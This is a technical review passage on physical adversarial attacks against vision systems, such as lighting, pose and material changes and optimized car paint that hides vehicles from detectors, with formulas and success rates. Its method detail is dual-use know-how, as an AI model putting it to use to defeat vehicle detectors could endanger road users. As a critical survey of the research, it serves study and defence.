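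They also attacked a network that answers questions about pictures of simple coloured solids, such as how many there are of one kind. The table gives success rates, with the typical colour change per pixel in brackets, in thousandths of the full range:

| What the attack changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% (5.7) | 99.6% (5.1) | 96.3% (2.1) |
| Surface normals | 89.3% (10.8) | 88.4% (9.3) | 83.7% (6.8) |
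| Illumination | 29.6% (25.8) | 14.2% (29.3) | 48.7% (9.5) |
| Material | 18.9% (25.8) | 3.4% (55.2) | 8.3% (12.3) |
| All three physical groups | 94.4% (18.1) | 94.9% (16.4) | 90.7% (8.8) |

The high success rate for normals is weak evidence about real objects, because there is one normal for every pixel, which gives this attack almost as much freedom as a pixel attack. Xiao and colleagues objected that changing normals under a fixed camera may produce implausible shapes, and normals that vary independently might not fit together into any surface. The normals probably also account for most of the combined attack's success. Illumination and material are a better test of what a few shared parameters can do, and attacks on them usually failed.

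Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with Blender, which produces better images but no gradients. They estimated each derivative by finite differences:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta_d} \approx \frac{C(\theta+\delta e_d)-C(\theta-\delta e_d)}{2\delta},$$

where $e_d$ changes only parameter $d$, and $\delta$ is a small step. This takes two renderings per parameter. The classification scenes had 14 parameters (five for lighting and three each for colour, position and rotation), so a full gradient needs 28 renderings. Doing the same for 600,000 pixel values would need 1.2 million.

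The physical attack succeeded on 14 of 102 images for AlexNet and 6 of 102 for ResNet-34, while the pixel attack succeeded on 99 and 102, respectively. For question answering, the physical attack succeeded in 22 of 100 cases and the pixel attack in 66. The successful attacks often worked by changing the colour of the object the question was about, even though the attack program had no access to the question. These rates are for small changes, because the loss penalized visible differences.

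Zeng and colleagues also tried the reverse, looking for normals, lighting and material that would reproduce adversarial images made by changing pixels. The match barely improved during the optimization. AlexNet kept the wrong label in only 8 cases, and in most of the others it returned to the correct one. They proposed using this as a defence, where a system would fit a physical scene to each image, render that scene and classify the result.

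They acknowledged that their optimizer might have missed suitable parameters. The defence also has a more basic gap, because any pixel perturbation has an exact physical explanation if the albedo may vary from point to point, as it does on a printed object. A renderer that allows detailed textures would reproduce the turtle's pattern faithfully, and the classifier would presumably still label the turtle a rifle.

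### Lighting as a set of coefficients

In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu and colleagues described the lighting with 49 spherical-harmonic coefficients for each of the three colours. The colour of a matte surface with albedo $\rho$ and normal $n$ is then

$$I = \rho \sum_{l,m} U_{l,m}\, c_l\, Y_l^m(n),$$

where $Y_l^m$ are the harmonics, $U_{l,m}$ the lighting coefficients, and $c_l$ constants that account for the surface collecting light from a whole hemisphere. The derivative with respect to a coefficient is simply $\rho\, c_l\, Y_l^m(n)$.

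Suppose the brightness of an environment is $0.5 + 0.45\cos\theta$ at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, so it falls from 0.95 overhead to 0.05 directly below. A surface collects light from a hemisphere, which reduces the contrast by a third, so its shading is $0.5 + 0.3\cos\theta$ when its normal is at angle $\theta$. With an albedo of 0.8 and a normal at 60°, the pixel is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52. Rotating the normal 10° towards the sky raises it to 0.554. The derivative, 0.8 × 0.3 × sin 60° = 0.208 per radian, gives an estimated rise of 0.036, close to the actual 0.034.

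If the surface stays still and the lighting coefficient rises from 0.3 to 0.33, upward-facing surfaces throughout the scene brighten by 0.024 and downward-facing ones darken by 0.024. Raising the coefficient to 0.4 would require a brightness of −0.1 from below, which no lamp can supply, so a designer has to check that the optimized light is physically possible.

To change the shape, Liu and colleagues also needed the derivative of a triangle's normal with respect to a corner $v$:

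$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial v} = \frac{h\,n^{\top}}{\lVert h\rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the shortest vector from the corner to the opposite edge. (The paper describes $h$ as pointing the other way, which would reverse the sign.) The factor $n^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the movement that leaves the triangle's plane.

These derivatives are fast to compute because they ignore changes in visibility. Liu and colleagues justified this by considering only infinitesimal movements, which is reasonable inside the outline, but at a silhouette their gradient lacks the edge term. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that such tiny shape changes are effectively similar to texture changes.

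The attacks usually needed fewer than ten steps. Under one optimized light, ResNet-101 classified a T-shirt as a miniskirt, but with only 28% confidence, compared with 21% for "T-shirt". Small changes to a banana's shape gave a more convincing result, changing the prediction from "banana" with 99% confidence to "slug" with 91%. Liu and colleagues tested 5,000 such examples on four other classifiers. Depending on the classifier, the lighting attacks succeeded in 44% to 81% of cases and the shape attacks in 40% to 71%.

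Lighting and shape attacks differed much more when the camera moved. A light optimized for one view succeeded in 29.4% of unseen views, and one optimized for five views succeeded in 64.2%. For shapes, the rates were 0.6% with one view and 3.6% with five. A likely reason is that light changes the shading in a coordinated way on every side of the object, while tiny dents depend on the exact pixels of one view.

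In another test, Liu and colleagues limited the lighting to natural skies, described by two angles for the sun and one number for haze. They still found adversarial examples, but with more difficulty.

They then used the attack in training a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding 100 images rendered under either random or adversarial lighting. They tested the network on 500 photographs they took of real oranges lit by a projector. Accuracy on these photographs was 4.6% without the extra images, 40.4% with random lighting and 65.8% with adversarial lighting, while accuracy on the normal test set stayed at about 77%.

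Unlike most such experiments, this one tested on real photographs, which is a strength. But every photograph showed an orange, so a network that had only become more likely to predict "orange" for any image would also have scored higher. Random lighting accounted for more than half of the improvement.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn and colleagues let objects turn freely, whereas Zeng and colleagues allowed only slight rotations. Alcorn's team bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the 30 best, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. Inception-v3 classified 83% of ordinary views of these models correctly, so the renderings were realistic enough for the network to recognize the objects.

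They then drew yaw, pitch, roll and position at random, with each angle uniform over the full circle. For the median object, Inception-v3 was correct in 3.09% of the samples, hence the widely quoted figure that it misclassifies 97% of pose space. Across all 30 objects, the model predicted 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

For targeted attacks, Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways of searching. They picked the 50 most common wrong labels for each object and tried to reach each of them from a good random starting pose:

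| Search method | Median share of attempts that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Random search | 78% |
| Finite differences with an ordinary renderer | 92% |
| Gradients from Neural 3D Mesh Renderer | 32% |

They warn that the last figure is not directly comparable with the others, but they found the differentiable renderer's gradients surprisingly noisy. Turning an object moves all its edges, and that renderer is least accurate at edges. Pose has only six parameters, so estimating gradients by finite differences takes few renderings, and the ordinary renderer was several orders of magnitude faster. A differentiable renderer is therefore a poor choice for this problem.

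The 97% figure describes the range that Alcorn and colleagues chose more than it predicts errors on a road. Most of the sampled poses are rare, and the sampling gave an upside-down fire truck as much weight as an upright one. With uniform angles, pitch and roll both leave the object within 30° of level in only about one sample in 18. A network that recognized every object in those poses and no others would still fail on 94% of the samples. The furthest objects were also at least 3.5 times as far away as any in the initial check.

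Alcorn and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that training images contain few strange views because photographers prefer certain ones. They also call assigning a class to an arbitrary pose an "ill-posed" task. Even a person looking from directly below might not be able to tell a fire truck from another lorry.

Their test of small rotations is harder to dismiss. They started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one angle at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8° for pitch, 9° for roll and 10° for yaw, which a steep road could produce. However, they drew the starting poses from the random samples, and many of these may already have been close to poses that the network misclassified.

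The results are weak evidence of transfer to AlexNet. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so selecting poses that fooled Inception-v3 made almost no difference. The two networks gave the same wrong label in only 10.1% of cases. The detector YOLOv3 got 75.5% of the same poses wrong.

Training AlexNet on strange poses helped much more with the objects it was trained on than with new ones. Its error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on the 30 training objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on new objects from some of the same classes. Thirty objects are very few, so training on a larger collection might still work for new objects.

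*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, places this work on the boundary between adversarial robustness and generalization to unfamiliar inputs. Later researchers have mostly treated it as work on generalization. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) separates the two kinds of pose that the objection is about. It uses about 27,540 images of objects rotated into unusual positions and a separate dataset of objects in natural poses.

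*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that newer vision networks, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were still unreliable on unusual poses, while Gemini 1.5 did very well. People also did well, but their performance fell to the level of the networks when they saw the images only briefly. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5.

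An attacker can choose the pose of their own object, for example by parking a trailer at an odd angle, but cannot control someone else's bus or the camera. For ordinary road users, strange poses are mainly an accident risk, because a car that fails to recognize an overturned truck may hit it.

### What an attacker could control

Xiaohui Zeng told CVPR Daily that physical perturbations are very difficult to carry out in the real world. Recent work on lighting has mostly avoided this difficulty by editing photographs.

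*When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) added three artificial lights to each photograph, each defined by its position in the image, brightness and radius. An evolutionary search adjusted these 12 numbers, and IC-Light, a generative model, redrew the photograph under the new lighting. On 300 photographs of everyday objects, the accuracy of one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fell from 97% to 46%. Random lights already lowered it to 71%, so about half of the drop required no optimization. A larger version fell only from 98% to 84%.

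The lighting changes made the images look less natural, with GPT-4o's average rating falling from 3.65 for the originals to 2.11 for the attacked versions on a four-point scale. The lights also have no depth, so the 12 numbers aren't enough to determine where to put a real lamp.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, used the same relighting model, IC-Light, to attack systems that caption images or answer questions about them. They took a plausible light direction and two colours from GPT-4o, then adjusted the colours with gradient steps, whereas Liu, Ruan and colleagues had treated IC-Light as non-differentiable. In a second stage, Yang and colleagues also optimized the pixels of the image that controls the lighting in IC-Light. This restores much of the freedom of a pixel attack, and no simple lamp could produce the resulting light.

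An attacker could optimize a light pattern in advance and produce it with a real lamp, projector or laser. Liu, Ruan and colleagues note in their review of such attacks that bright surroundings overpower the added light, although some newer methods that redirect natural light are less affected. Attackers cannot control the sun or haze, so they have to wait for the conditions they need.

Materials are easier to control because an attacker can buy them. *MOBA* (2025) selects a real material whose reflections a LiDAR sensor records strongly and consistently. It uses the Oren–Nayar model, a BRDF for rough matte surfaces. Because a LiDAR sensor receives light from the direction in which it sent it, the model's angle-dependent part simplifies to

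$$A\cos\theta + B\sin^2\theta,\qquad A = 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{2(\sigma^2+0.33)},\quad B = \frac{0.45\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+0.09},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and the normal, and $\sigma$ is the roughness. A perfectly smooth matte surface ($\sigma = 0$) returns half as much light at 60° as it does face-on. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the value only falls from 0.78 to 0.64. A rough surface therefore looks more alike to the scanner from different angles. But MOBA is a backdoor attack, which means that the attacker must first plant examples in the detector's training data. The material alone doesn't mislead an ordinary detector.

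*MEC-Patch* (2026) targets detectors that combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one. It accounts for a material's emissivity, or how strongly the material gives off heat radiation compared with an ideal emitter at the same temperature. Polished metal has low emissivity, so it can look cold to an infrared camera even when it is warm. A heuristic search arranges the patches. Patches designed against the detector YOLOv11 still succeeded in 59.9% of cases against Faster R-CNN.

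Both methods use the properties of real materials instead of optimizing surface properties freely. This is sensible because free optimization may produce a roughness of 0.37 at one point and 0.81 a millimetre away, which a painter could not easily reproduce with a few varnishes. *R-PGA* takes a similar approach for vehicles. It models albedo, metalness, roughness and normals separately, but puts the adversarial pattern in the albedo, which an attacker can print.

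## Textures for vehicles in outdoor scenes

The printable pattern in *R-PGA* continues research on car paint that began several years earlier. Cars are an attractive target partly because, as Suryanto, Kim and colleagues point out in *DTA* (2022), people may paint their own cars, whereas tampering with a traffic sign is illegal and the authorities would probably remove the altered sign.

Painting full-size cars for thousands of tests costs too much, so most researchers work in the simulator CARLA, which renders cars with shadows, transparent windows and weather but provides no gradients. Neural 3D Mesh Renderer provides gradients, but it renders the car alone and in simple light, so the car doesn't match the street around it. Neither renderer provides both a realistic image and its gradient with respect to the texture, and the designer needs both, so every method has to approximate something.

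### A network that imitates everything

An early attack, *CAMOU*, replaces both the simulator and the detector with a neural network. Let $c$ be the paint pattern, $t$ the scene and camera position, $R$ the simulator and $g$ the detector's score for the car. The network $V$ learns to predict the score directly from the pattern:

$$V(c,t) \approx g(R(c,t)).$$

The method alternates between training $V$ on scores from the real simulator and detector, and changing the pattern in the direction that lowers the score $V$ predicts. It needs only the gradient of $V$, so it also works when the detector is a black box. *CAMOU* reports that the pattern hides a vehicle in many test cases and also works on other vehicles, in other surroundings and against other detectors.

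The weakness is that a network can predict scores fairly well and still get their slopes wrong. Suppose making one block of the pattern greener lowers the true score from 0.90 to 0.88. A network with errors of 0.03 might predict 0.87 before the change and 0.91 after it, so the optimizer would avoid a change that helps the attack.

Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, ran into this problem when they reimplemented the method. Their network was accurate only within a small range of colours and gave no useful gradients after a few updates, so later updates fooled the network but not the detector. They lacked the original code and some of the details, so their reimplementation may be at fault.

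"Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator" optimizes a car texture without gradients. It enlarges each cell of a 16 × 16 pattern to a block of 32 × 32 texels and repeats the result four times in each direction to fill CARLA's 2048 × 2048 car texture. The search keeps random changes that lower the detector's average score over 16 views. With the paper's settings, it tries at least 1,600 patterns and renders more than 25,000 images.

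They tested the patterns from 96 views. The detector, Light-Head R-CNN, found a plain black car in 91% of the images, a car with random blocks in 57%, and a car with optimized blocks in 39%. Random blocks alone produced about two-thirds of the total drop. When they enlarged random patterns smoothly, without hard-edged blocks, the detector found the car in 88% of the images. Random blocks probably work because a mosaic-covered car is unfamiliar to a detector trained on ordinary photographs, as Tu and colleagues found for cars with a couch on the roof. A test of car paint therefore needs both a plain car and a random pattern as controls.

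### A rendered car in a simulated photograph

*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) returned to the mesh renderer, which gives correct texture gradients, and optimized a texture for the entire car except the windows, tyres and lights. For each CARLA image, the renderer draws the painted car from the recorded camera position. A segmentation network marks the pixels of the original car, and the rendered pixels replace them. Chen and colleagues later composited their robot scenes in the same way.

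The gradient runs from the YOLOv3 detector through the pasted pixels to the texels. The loss sums the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the confidence that the box contains any object, the probability of "car", and a smoothness penalty like the one in *MeshAdv*.

Most of the error comes from incorrect lighting. Suppose the car stands in the shade of a building, where the correct shading is 0.2, but the mesh renderer uses 0.65. Two texels with red values of 0.8 and 0.4 then differ by 0.26 in the pasted image but by only 0.08 in a correct one. The optimization would rely on a contrast that is more than two-thirds smaller in the real scene. Mistakes in the mask add error along the car's outline.

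Wang and colleagues optimized the texture on 12,500 images and tested it on 3,000. They measured the share of images in which a detector found the car, a simpler metric than average precision. The texture had not been optimized against any of the four detectors in their main comparison. The share fell from 92% to 32% for YOLOv5, from 86% to 34% for Faster R-CNN, from 82% to 29% for SSD, and from 89% to 31% for Mask R-CNN.

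Covering the whole car explains only part of FCA's advantage over DAS, an earlier attack that painted just the bonnet, roof and doors. YOLOv5 detected 73% of cars with the DAS pattern. Extending the pattern over the entire car reduced the detection rate to 61%, well above FCA's 32%.

The test images also appear to be composites, which would favour a texture optimized on composites. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied FCA's texture inside CARLA, so that the simulator itself rendered the painted car. Faster R-CNN still reached an AP@0.5 of 68% on the painted car, compared with 96% on the unpainted one. The scenes and the measure differ from those in *FCA*, but the texture clearly lost much of its effect.

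### Learning how a scene changes a colour

Suryanto and colleagues also used a neural network, but for a much smaller part of the task than *CAMOU* did. Their network predicts only how a car's paint will look in a particular scene, and the detector's gradient is exact.

The input is a CARLA image of the car in one flat reference colour, with the background removed. From this image, the network produces four colour images $F_1$ to $F_4$ and uses them to turn any other paint $\eta$ into its appearance in the scene. The supplement to *DTA* shows the order of the steps, which amount to

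$$x = (\eta - F_1 + F_2)\circ F_3 + F_4 .$$

The network computes the four images without $\eta$ as an input, so the derivative of a pixel with respect to its paint is $F_3$. $F_3$ is the shading from the earlier mesh formula, except that the network has learned it from a realistic renderer. If $F_3$ is 0.65 and the other terms add 0.05 of reflected sky, a red value of 0.8 appears as 0.57. On a tyre, $F_3$ is close to zero and $F_4$ supplies the tyre's colour, so the designer doesn't have to mark the unpainted parts by hand.

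The 30,000 training images showed a Toyota Camry at 75 places in one CARLA town, from eight directions and in 50 flat colours. On new places and colours, the typical error was about 2.6% of the full brightness range. The test cars also had a single flat colour, so this figure doesn't measure errors in a detailed pattern. The formula can't represent light that bounces from one painted block onto another, and the background stays the same whatever colour the car is.

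The placement of the pattern causes another error because a real car body is not flat. During optimization, the program tilts and scales a flat sheet of repeated 16 × 16 tiles to match the car's orientation, then cuts it to the car's outline. Suryanto and colleagues acknowledge that this may be inaccurate for complex shapes, and compensate by randomly shifting, scaling and rotating the sheet.

For the evaluation they let CARLA draw the painted car at 200 places in four other towns, from 108 camera positions at each. They optimized separate patterns against EfficientDet-D0 and YOLOv4. They also moved the EfficientDet-D0 patterns to an Audi TT and tested them on three other detectors. The table gives AP@0.5:

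| Paint | EfficientDet-D0 | YOLOv4 | SSD (Audi) | Faster R-CNN (Audi) | Mask R-CNN (Audi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98% | 99% | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| Random blocks | 62% | 89% | 52% | 69% | 74% |
| CAMOU, rebuilt | 53% | 81% | 27% | 55% | 65% |
| Search without gradients | 46% | 77% | 27% | 56% | 64% |
| DTA | 34% | 76% | 18% | 41% | 56% |

CAMOU worked better here than it had for Wu and colleagues, but it beat random blocks by only eight or nine points on the two detectors it was optimized against. DTA was the most effective in every column. Against YOLOv4, however, it beat Wu and colleagues' gradient-free search by only one point, so its gradients helped little there. A 16 × 16 pattern has only 768 colour values, few enough for a long search to do well without gradients.

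Suryanto and colleagues also 3D-printed two Teslas at 1:10 scale. The pattern reduced EfficientDet-D0's AP@0.5 from 94% to 34%, but without a third car covered in random blocks, the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the optimization.

### Wrapping a pattern around a panel

*RenderBender* divides vehicle textures into world-aligned patterns, UV textures, and textures that a neural renderer generates from the 3D shape. The choice of mapping matters most where the car body curves. For example, a pattern with tiles 10 cm long might cover a roof edge that bends from horizontal to vertical in a quarter circle with a radius of 30 cm. This edge is 47 cm long measured along the metal.

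In its simplest form, world-aligned mapping looks up a colour from a point's position in space but ignores one direction. If that direction is height, the pattern falls on the car like an image from a slide projector shining straight down, and it stretches by $1/\cos\phi$ where the surface slopes at an angle $\phi$ from the horizontal. On a panel that curves down towards a door, for example, three repeats of the same tile might measure 10, 12 and 25 cm. On the vertical door itself, the pattern would smear into stripes. DTA used this method in CARLA because it needs no preparation and works on any car.

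Triplanar mapping projects the pattern from three directions and blends the results according to the surface normal $n$:

$$c = w_x P(y,z) + w_y P(x,z) + w_z P(x,y), \qquad w_k = \frac{|n_k|^q}{\sum_j |n_j|^q}.$$

Here $P$ is the pattern and $q$ controls how abruptly one projection replaces another. With $q = 4$, a part of the panel tilted by 30° takes 90% of its colour from the top projection and 10% from the side projection. At 45° the shares are equal. The stronger projection is never stretched by more than a factor of 1.41. Blending lowers contrast around the bend. If the two projections give red values of 0.8 and 0.2 at 45°, the blended value is 0.5, and a sharp block edge can disappear.

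A UV texture can follow the panel's surface, so the panel holds 4.7 tiles of equal length, although a panel that curves in two directions always needs some stretching. The texture also doesn't have to repeat across the car, and at 2048 × 2048 texels it has about 12.6 million colour values. But it fits only the car model with that UV map, and a texel on the left door gets no gradient from a view of the right side, whereas almost every view contributes to the gradient of every texel in a repeated pattern.

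In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) criticized earlier attacks for working only on a specific target, and adopted triplanar mapping so that one pattern could cover different vehicles. The optimized variable is still a small pattern. Each pixel's position and normal determine which parts of the pattern it shows, and its gradient returns to those parts in proportion to the blending weights. According to *RenderBender*, the new mapping also handles more complex shapes than the old one.

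A universal pattern still needs some work for each car model, because three blended projections can't be sprayed onto a car body. A print shop would have to prepare separate sheets for each model. Liang and colleagues found that YOLOv3 reached an AP@0.5 of 32% on a car with the ACTIVE texture and 54% with the DTA texture, but they had first converted both patterns to UV textures, which may have affected the patterns' quality.

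### Adding light and weather to a mesh renderer

FCA places the pattern correctly but gets the lighting wrong, and DTA has roughly the opposite problem. *RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) combines their strengths. Its mesh renderer places the texture on the car, and a network adds the effects of lighting and weather to the rendered image. *RenderBender* describes this network as an encoder-decoder that extracts features of the environment. Gradients pass back from the detector through the network and the mesh renderer to the texture.

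Less of the rendering is learned than in DTA, because the network no longer compensates for crude placement of the pattern. The network still estimates light from examples instead of solving the rendering equation, so an unfamiliar sky or a strong reflection could cause errors. Zhou and colleagues also optimized the texture on images from several kinds of weather, so that EOT covers atmospheric conditions as well as camera positions. They tested their method on six detectors and report that it outperformed earlier methods in simulation and in the real world.

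*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RAUCA-E2E, an end-to-end version that optimizes the UV texture directly. *R-PGA* explains the change as a way to reduce sampling errors. Neural 3D Mesh Renderer stores a separate block of texels for each triangle, while CARLA and a print shop need one continuous image. Converting between the two formats requires resampling the colours. For example, a UV texel on the border between a red and a white triangle may turn pink, a colour that was never shown to the detector during optimization. With direct UV optimization, the designer exports the same texels that received the gradients.

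### Uneven and conflicting gradients

By 2025 some researchers had shifted their focus from the renderer to the gradients. Liang and colleagues identified two problems and proposed a method known in later papers as GCAC.

When a car is far from the camera, most of its texture receives no gradient, a problem that nvdiffrast solves with mipmaps. Suppose a door is 512 texels wide and spans 256 pixels at 5 metres but only 85 at 15 metres. If each pixel reads one texel, one texel in four receives a gradient at 5 metres and one in 36 at 15 metres. The other texels don't change, so the texture turns into scattered dots that will be sampled differently at another distance.

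For each texel without a gradient, GCAC copies the gradient of the nearest texel that has one, up to a maximum distance. In the example at 15 metres, the sampled texels are six apart, so a limit of five fills every gap. With mipmaps, the gradient matches the image the detector received, whereas GCAC assigns gradients to texels that had no influence on that image. Copying probably works because neighbouring texels should change together anyway for a pattern to remain visible from further away. The published ablation varies the distance limit but does not compare GCAC with mipmaps.

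The other problem is that some views in a batch pull the same texels in opposite directions, while near-identical views repeat each other. GCAC sorts the views by their loss, with the least successful view first, and removes from each gradient $g_i$ whatever overlaps with the gradients before it:

$$g_i^{\perp} = g_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{g_i\cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp}\rVert^2}\, g_j^{\perp}.$$

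GCAC then averages the adjusted gradients. Suppose a difficult view has the gradient (1, 0) and an easier one has (−0.8, 0.6). The ordinary average is (0.1, 0.3), and moving against it with a step size of 0.1 lowers the loss of both views by 0.01. GCAC changes the easier view's gradient to (0, 0.6), so the average becomes (0.5, 0.3). The same step size now lowers the difficult view's loss by 0.05 but raises the easier view's loss by 0.022.

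The views still conflict, but GCAC favours the difficult one. If the easier view gets much worse, GCAC will prioritise it in a later step. The benefit is clearer for redundant views, since ten almost identical side views no longer outweigh a single view from behind.

Liang and colleagues optimized a texture for an Audi E-Tron against YOLOv3, using 20,000 CARLA images. They tested two changes to the optimization, one that copies gradients and one that sorts and separates the views to handle conflicts. With neither change, AP@0.5 was 11.8% for YOLOv3 and 41.0% for Faster R-CNN. Copying gradients alone reduced these to 3.5% and 18.3%, sorting and separating the views alone reduced them to 8.6% and 31.6%, and both together reduced them to 2.2% and 14.6%. Copying accounted for most of the improvement and made each step 18% slower, while sorting and separating the views added about 5%.

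They also tested the earlier textures on the same car. In the table, a camera elevation of 0° means a view from the car's own height, and the average covers eight elevations up to 60°. All figures are AP@0.5, for YOLOv3 unless marked otherwise:

| Texture | Elevation 0° | Average, 0° to 60° | Noon light | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 97.6% | 90.2% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| FCA | 93.4% | 52.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
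| DTA | 76.8% | 54.5% | 69.5% | 66.2% |
| ACTIVE | 65.2% | 32.2% | 50.3% | 46.1% |
| RAUCA | 38.7% | 13.2% | 29.6% | 23.3% |
| GCAC | 12.5% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 14.6% |

The average overstates how well the textures work from a self-driving car's viewpoint. A camera behind a windscreen sees the car ahead from an elevation of a few degrees, while views from 45° or 60° are more typical of a drone or a camera on a building. At 60°, YOLOv3 reached only 45% even on the unpainted car. At 0°, FCA had almost no effect, and the detection figure for RAUCA was three times its average. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which the texture doesn't cover and a low camera sees clearly. They found the same weakness at low angles on a 1:24 scale model.

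According to the paper's abstract, the method's attack success rate across angles is 11.03% higher than RAUCA's. This figure is the gap in percentage points between the two methods' average precision (AP@0.5) scores, 13.19% and 2.16%. The main results come from a single distance (10 metres) and sunset light, although separate tests covered 5 to 15 metres and five weather settings.

RAUCA's results varied more with the weather than GCAC's, which is surprising because RAUCA's network is designed to handle such changes, while Liang and colleagues' rendering formula for GCAC has no term for light. AP@0.5 ranged from 13% at sunset to 30% at noon for RAUCA, but stayed between 2% and 5% for GCAC. Accurate light may matter less than a strong pattern that works even when the light is inaccurate. But on Faster R-CNN, the unmodified version of Liang and colleagues' method, at 41%, did much worse than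 RAUCA, at 23%, so RAUCA's more realistic images may have helped its texture to transfer.

According to *R-PGA*, GRAC, another attack from 2025, models how light interacts with the scene and gives the gradients different weights to make the texture more robust. Reweighting can reduce a view's influence without changing the direction of its gradient, whereas GCAC removes part of the gradient. Combining the light model with reweighting gave GRAC no clear advantage in *R-PGA*'s common test, where average AP@0.5 over six detectors was 22% for GRAC, 23% for RAUCA, 18% for GCAC and 13% for RAUCA-E2E.

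## Radiance fields and Gaussian splats as renderers

The vehicle attacks described so far start from a finished mesh of the car, and most also need a simulator to render the street. An attacker who wants to hide one particular van may have neither. Radiance fields and Gaussian splats can be built from ordinary photographs instead. The program that fits them to the photographs is a differentiable renderer, so it also supplies gradients.

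### Rebuilding a scene from photographs

A neural radiance field (NeRF), which Mildenhall and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a learned function that gives a density and a colour at each point in space. Gaussian splatting, which Kerbl and colleagues introduced in 2023, stores a scene as a large set of semi-transparent ellipsoids called Gaussians or splats. Each splat has a position, a size along three axes, a rotation, an opacity and a colour.

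Both methods begin with photographs taken from many sides, often frames from a video. A program finds details that appear in several photographs and uses them to calculate where each camera stood, a step known as structure from motion. It then renders the scene from one of those positions, compares the result with the real photograph, and uses the gradient of the difference to adjust the scene. After many thousands of repetitions, the renderings look like the photographs. The matched details also give a rough cloud of 3D points, which Gaussian splatting uses as its first splats.

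To turn this into an attack, the designer keeps the renderer and replaces the difference from the photographs with the attack loss.

The fitted scene only has to reproduce the photographs, so its internal geometry can be wrong. Splats may sit below the surface of a door and show through it from a new angle. The colours also include the lighting in the photographs. These faults matter to a designer who wants to print a pattern, though not much to someone who wants a virtual tour of a house.

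### One sum for both

A camera ray passes through a series of sample points in a radiance field. Let $\sigma_i$ be the density at point $i$, $c_i$ its colour, and $\delta_i$ the distance to the next point. The colour of the pixel is

$$C = \sum_i T_i\,\alpha_i\,c_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 1-e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}, \qquad T_i = \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the opacity of one short stretch of the ray, and $T_i$ is the fraction of light from that stretch that gets through everything between it and the camera. A density of 9.2 per metre over 10 cm gives an opacity of 0.60.

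Splatting uses the same sum, except that $i$ now counts the splats that cover the pixel, from nearest to furthest, and each splat's opacity depends on how far the pixel lies from its centre:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j), \qquad \alpha_i = o_i\, e^{-\frac12 d_i^{\top} S_i^{-1} d_i}.$$

The opacity at the splat's centre is $o_i$, the offset from the centre to the pixel is $d_i$, and the matrix $S_i$ describes the splat's size and shape in the image.

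Suppose two splats with opacities of 0.6 and 0.5 cover a pixel. The front splat has a weight of 0.6. It lets through 40% of the light from behind it, so the back splat has a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the background. If the front splat, back splat and background have red values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the pixel's red value is 0.48 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.58.

The pixel's colour is a weighted sum of the splats' colours, so its derivative with respect to each splat's colour is that splat's weight. If the loss gradient at the pixel's red channel is −2 and the first two splats have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, their red values receive gradients of −1.2 and −0.4. In a good reconstruction of a car door, the front splats are nearly opaque. If they block 95% of the light, everything behind them shares the remaining weight of 0.05, so hidden splats receive little gradient.

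Moving a splat also changes the pixel gradually, so splat renderers don't need the special edge treatment that mesh renderers use. For example, a splat with a central opacity of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 2 pixels has an opacity of 0.60 at a distance of 2 pixels from its centre. If the splat moves 0.1 pixels closer, the opacity rises to 0.63. Splats are soft by construction, whereas Soft Rasterizer blurred a solid object to achieve something similar.

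Splats render much faster than radiance fields because they only need to be projected and sorted, while a radiance field has to evaluate a network at many points along every ray. Each splat also has its own colour values, whereas many points in a radiance field share the same network weights, so changing the colour of one spot on a door may alter others.

### Attacks through radiance fields

*Adv3D* (Li, Lian and Chen, 2023) uses a radiance field as the adversarial object. It attacks 3D detectors, which estimate a car's position in space as well as in the image. Li and colleagues trained the field to lower the detector's confidence in surrounding objects, hiding them much as the reshaped toy rabbit in *MeshAdv* hid a table. They report that the attack works across different poses, scenes and 3D detectors. They also propose adding adversarial examples to the training data as a defence.

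Printing such an object requires a mesh. TT3D, the method Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, produces one from a few photographs. It first fits a grid-based radiance field, which stores local features in a 3D grid and uses a small network to turn them into densities and colours. It then converts the field into a textured mesh and optimizes the texture and geometry together until classifiers output a chosen wrong class.

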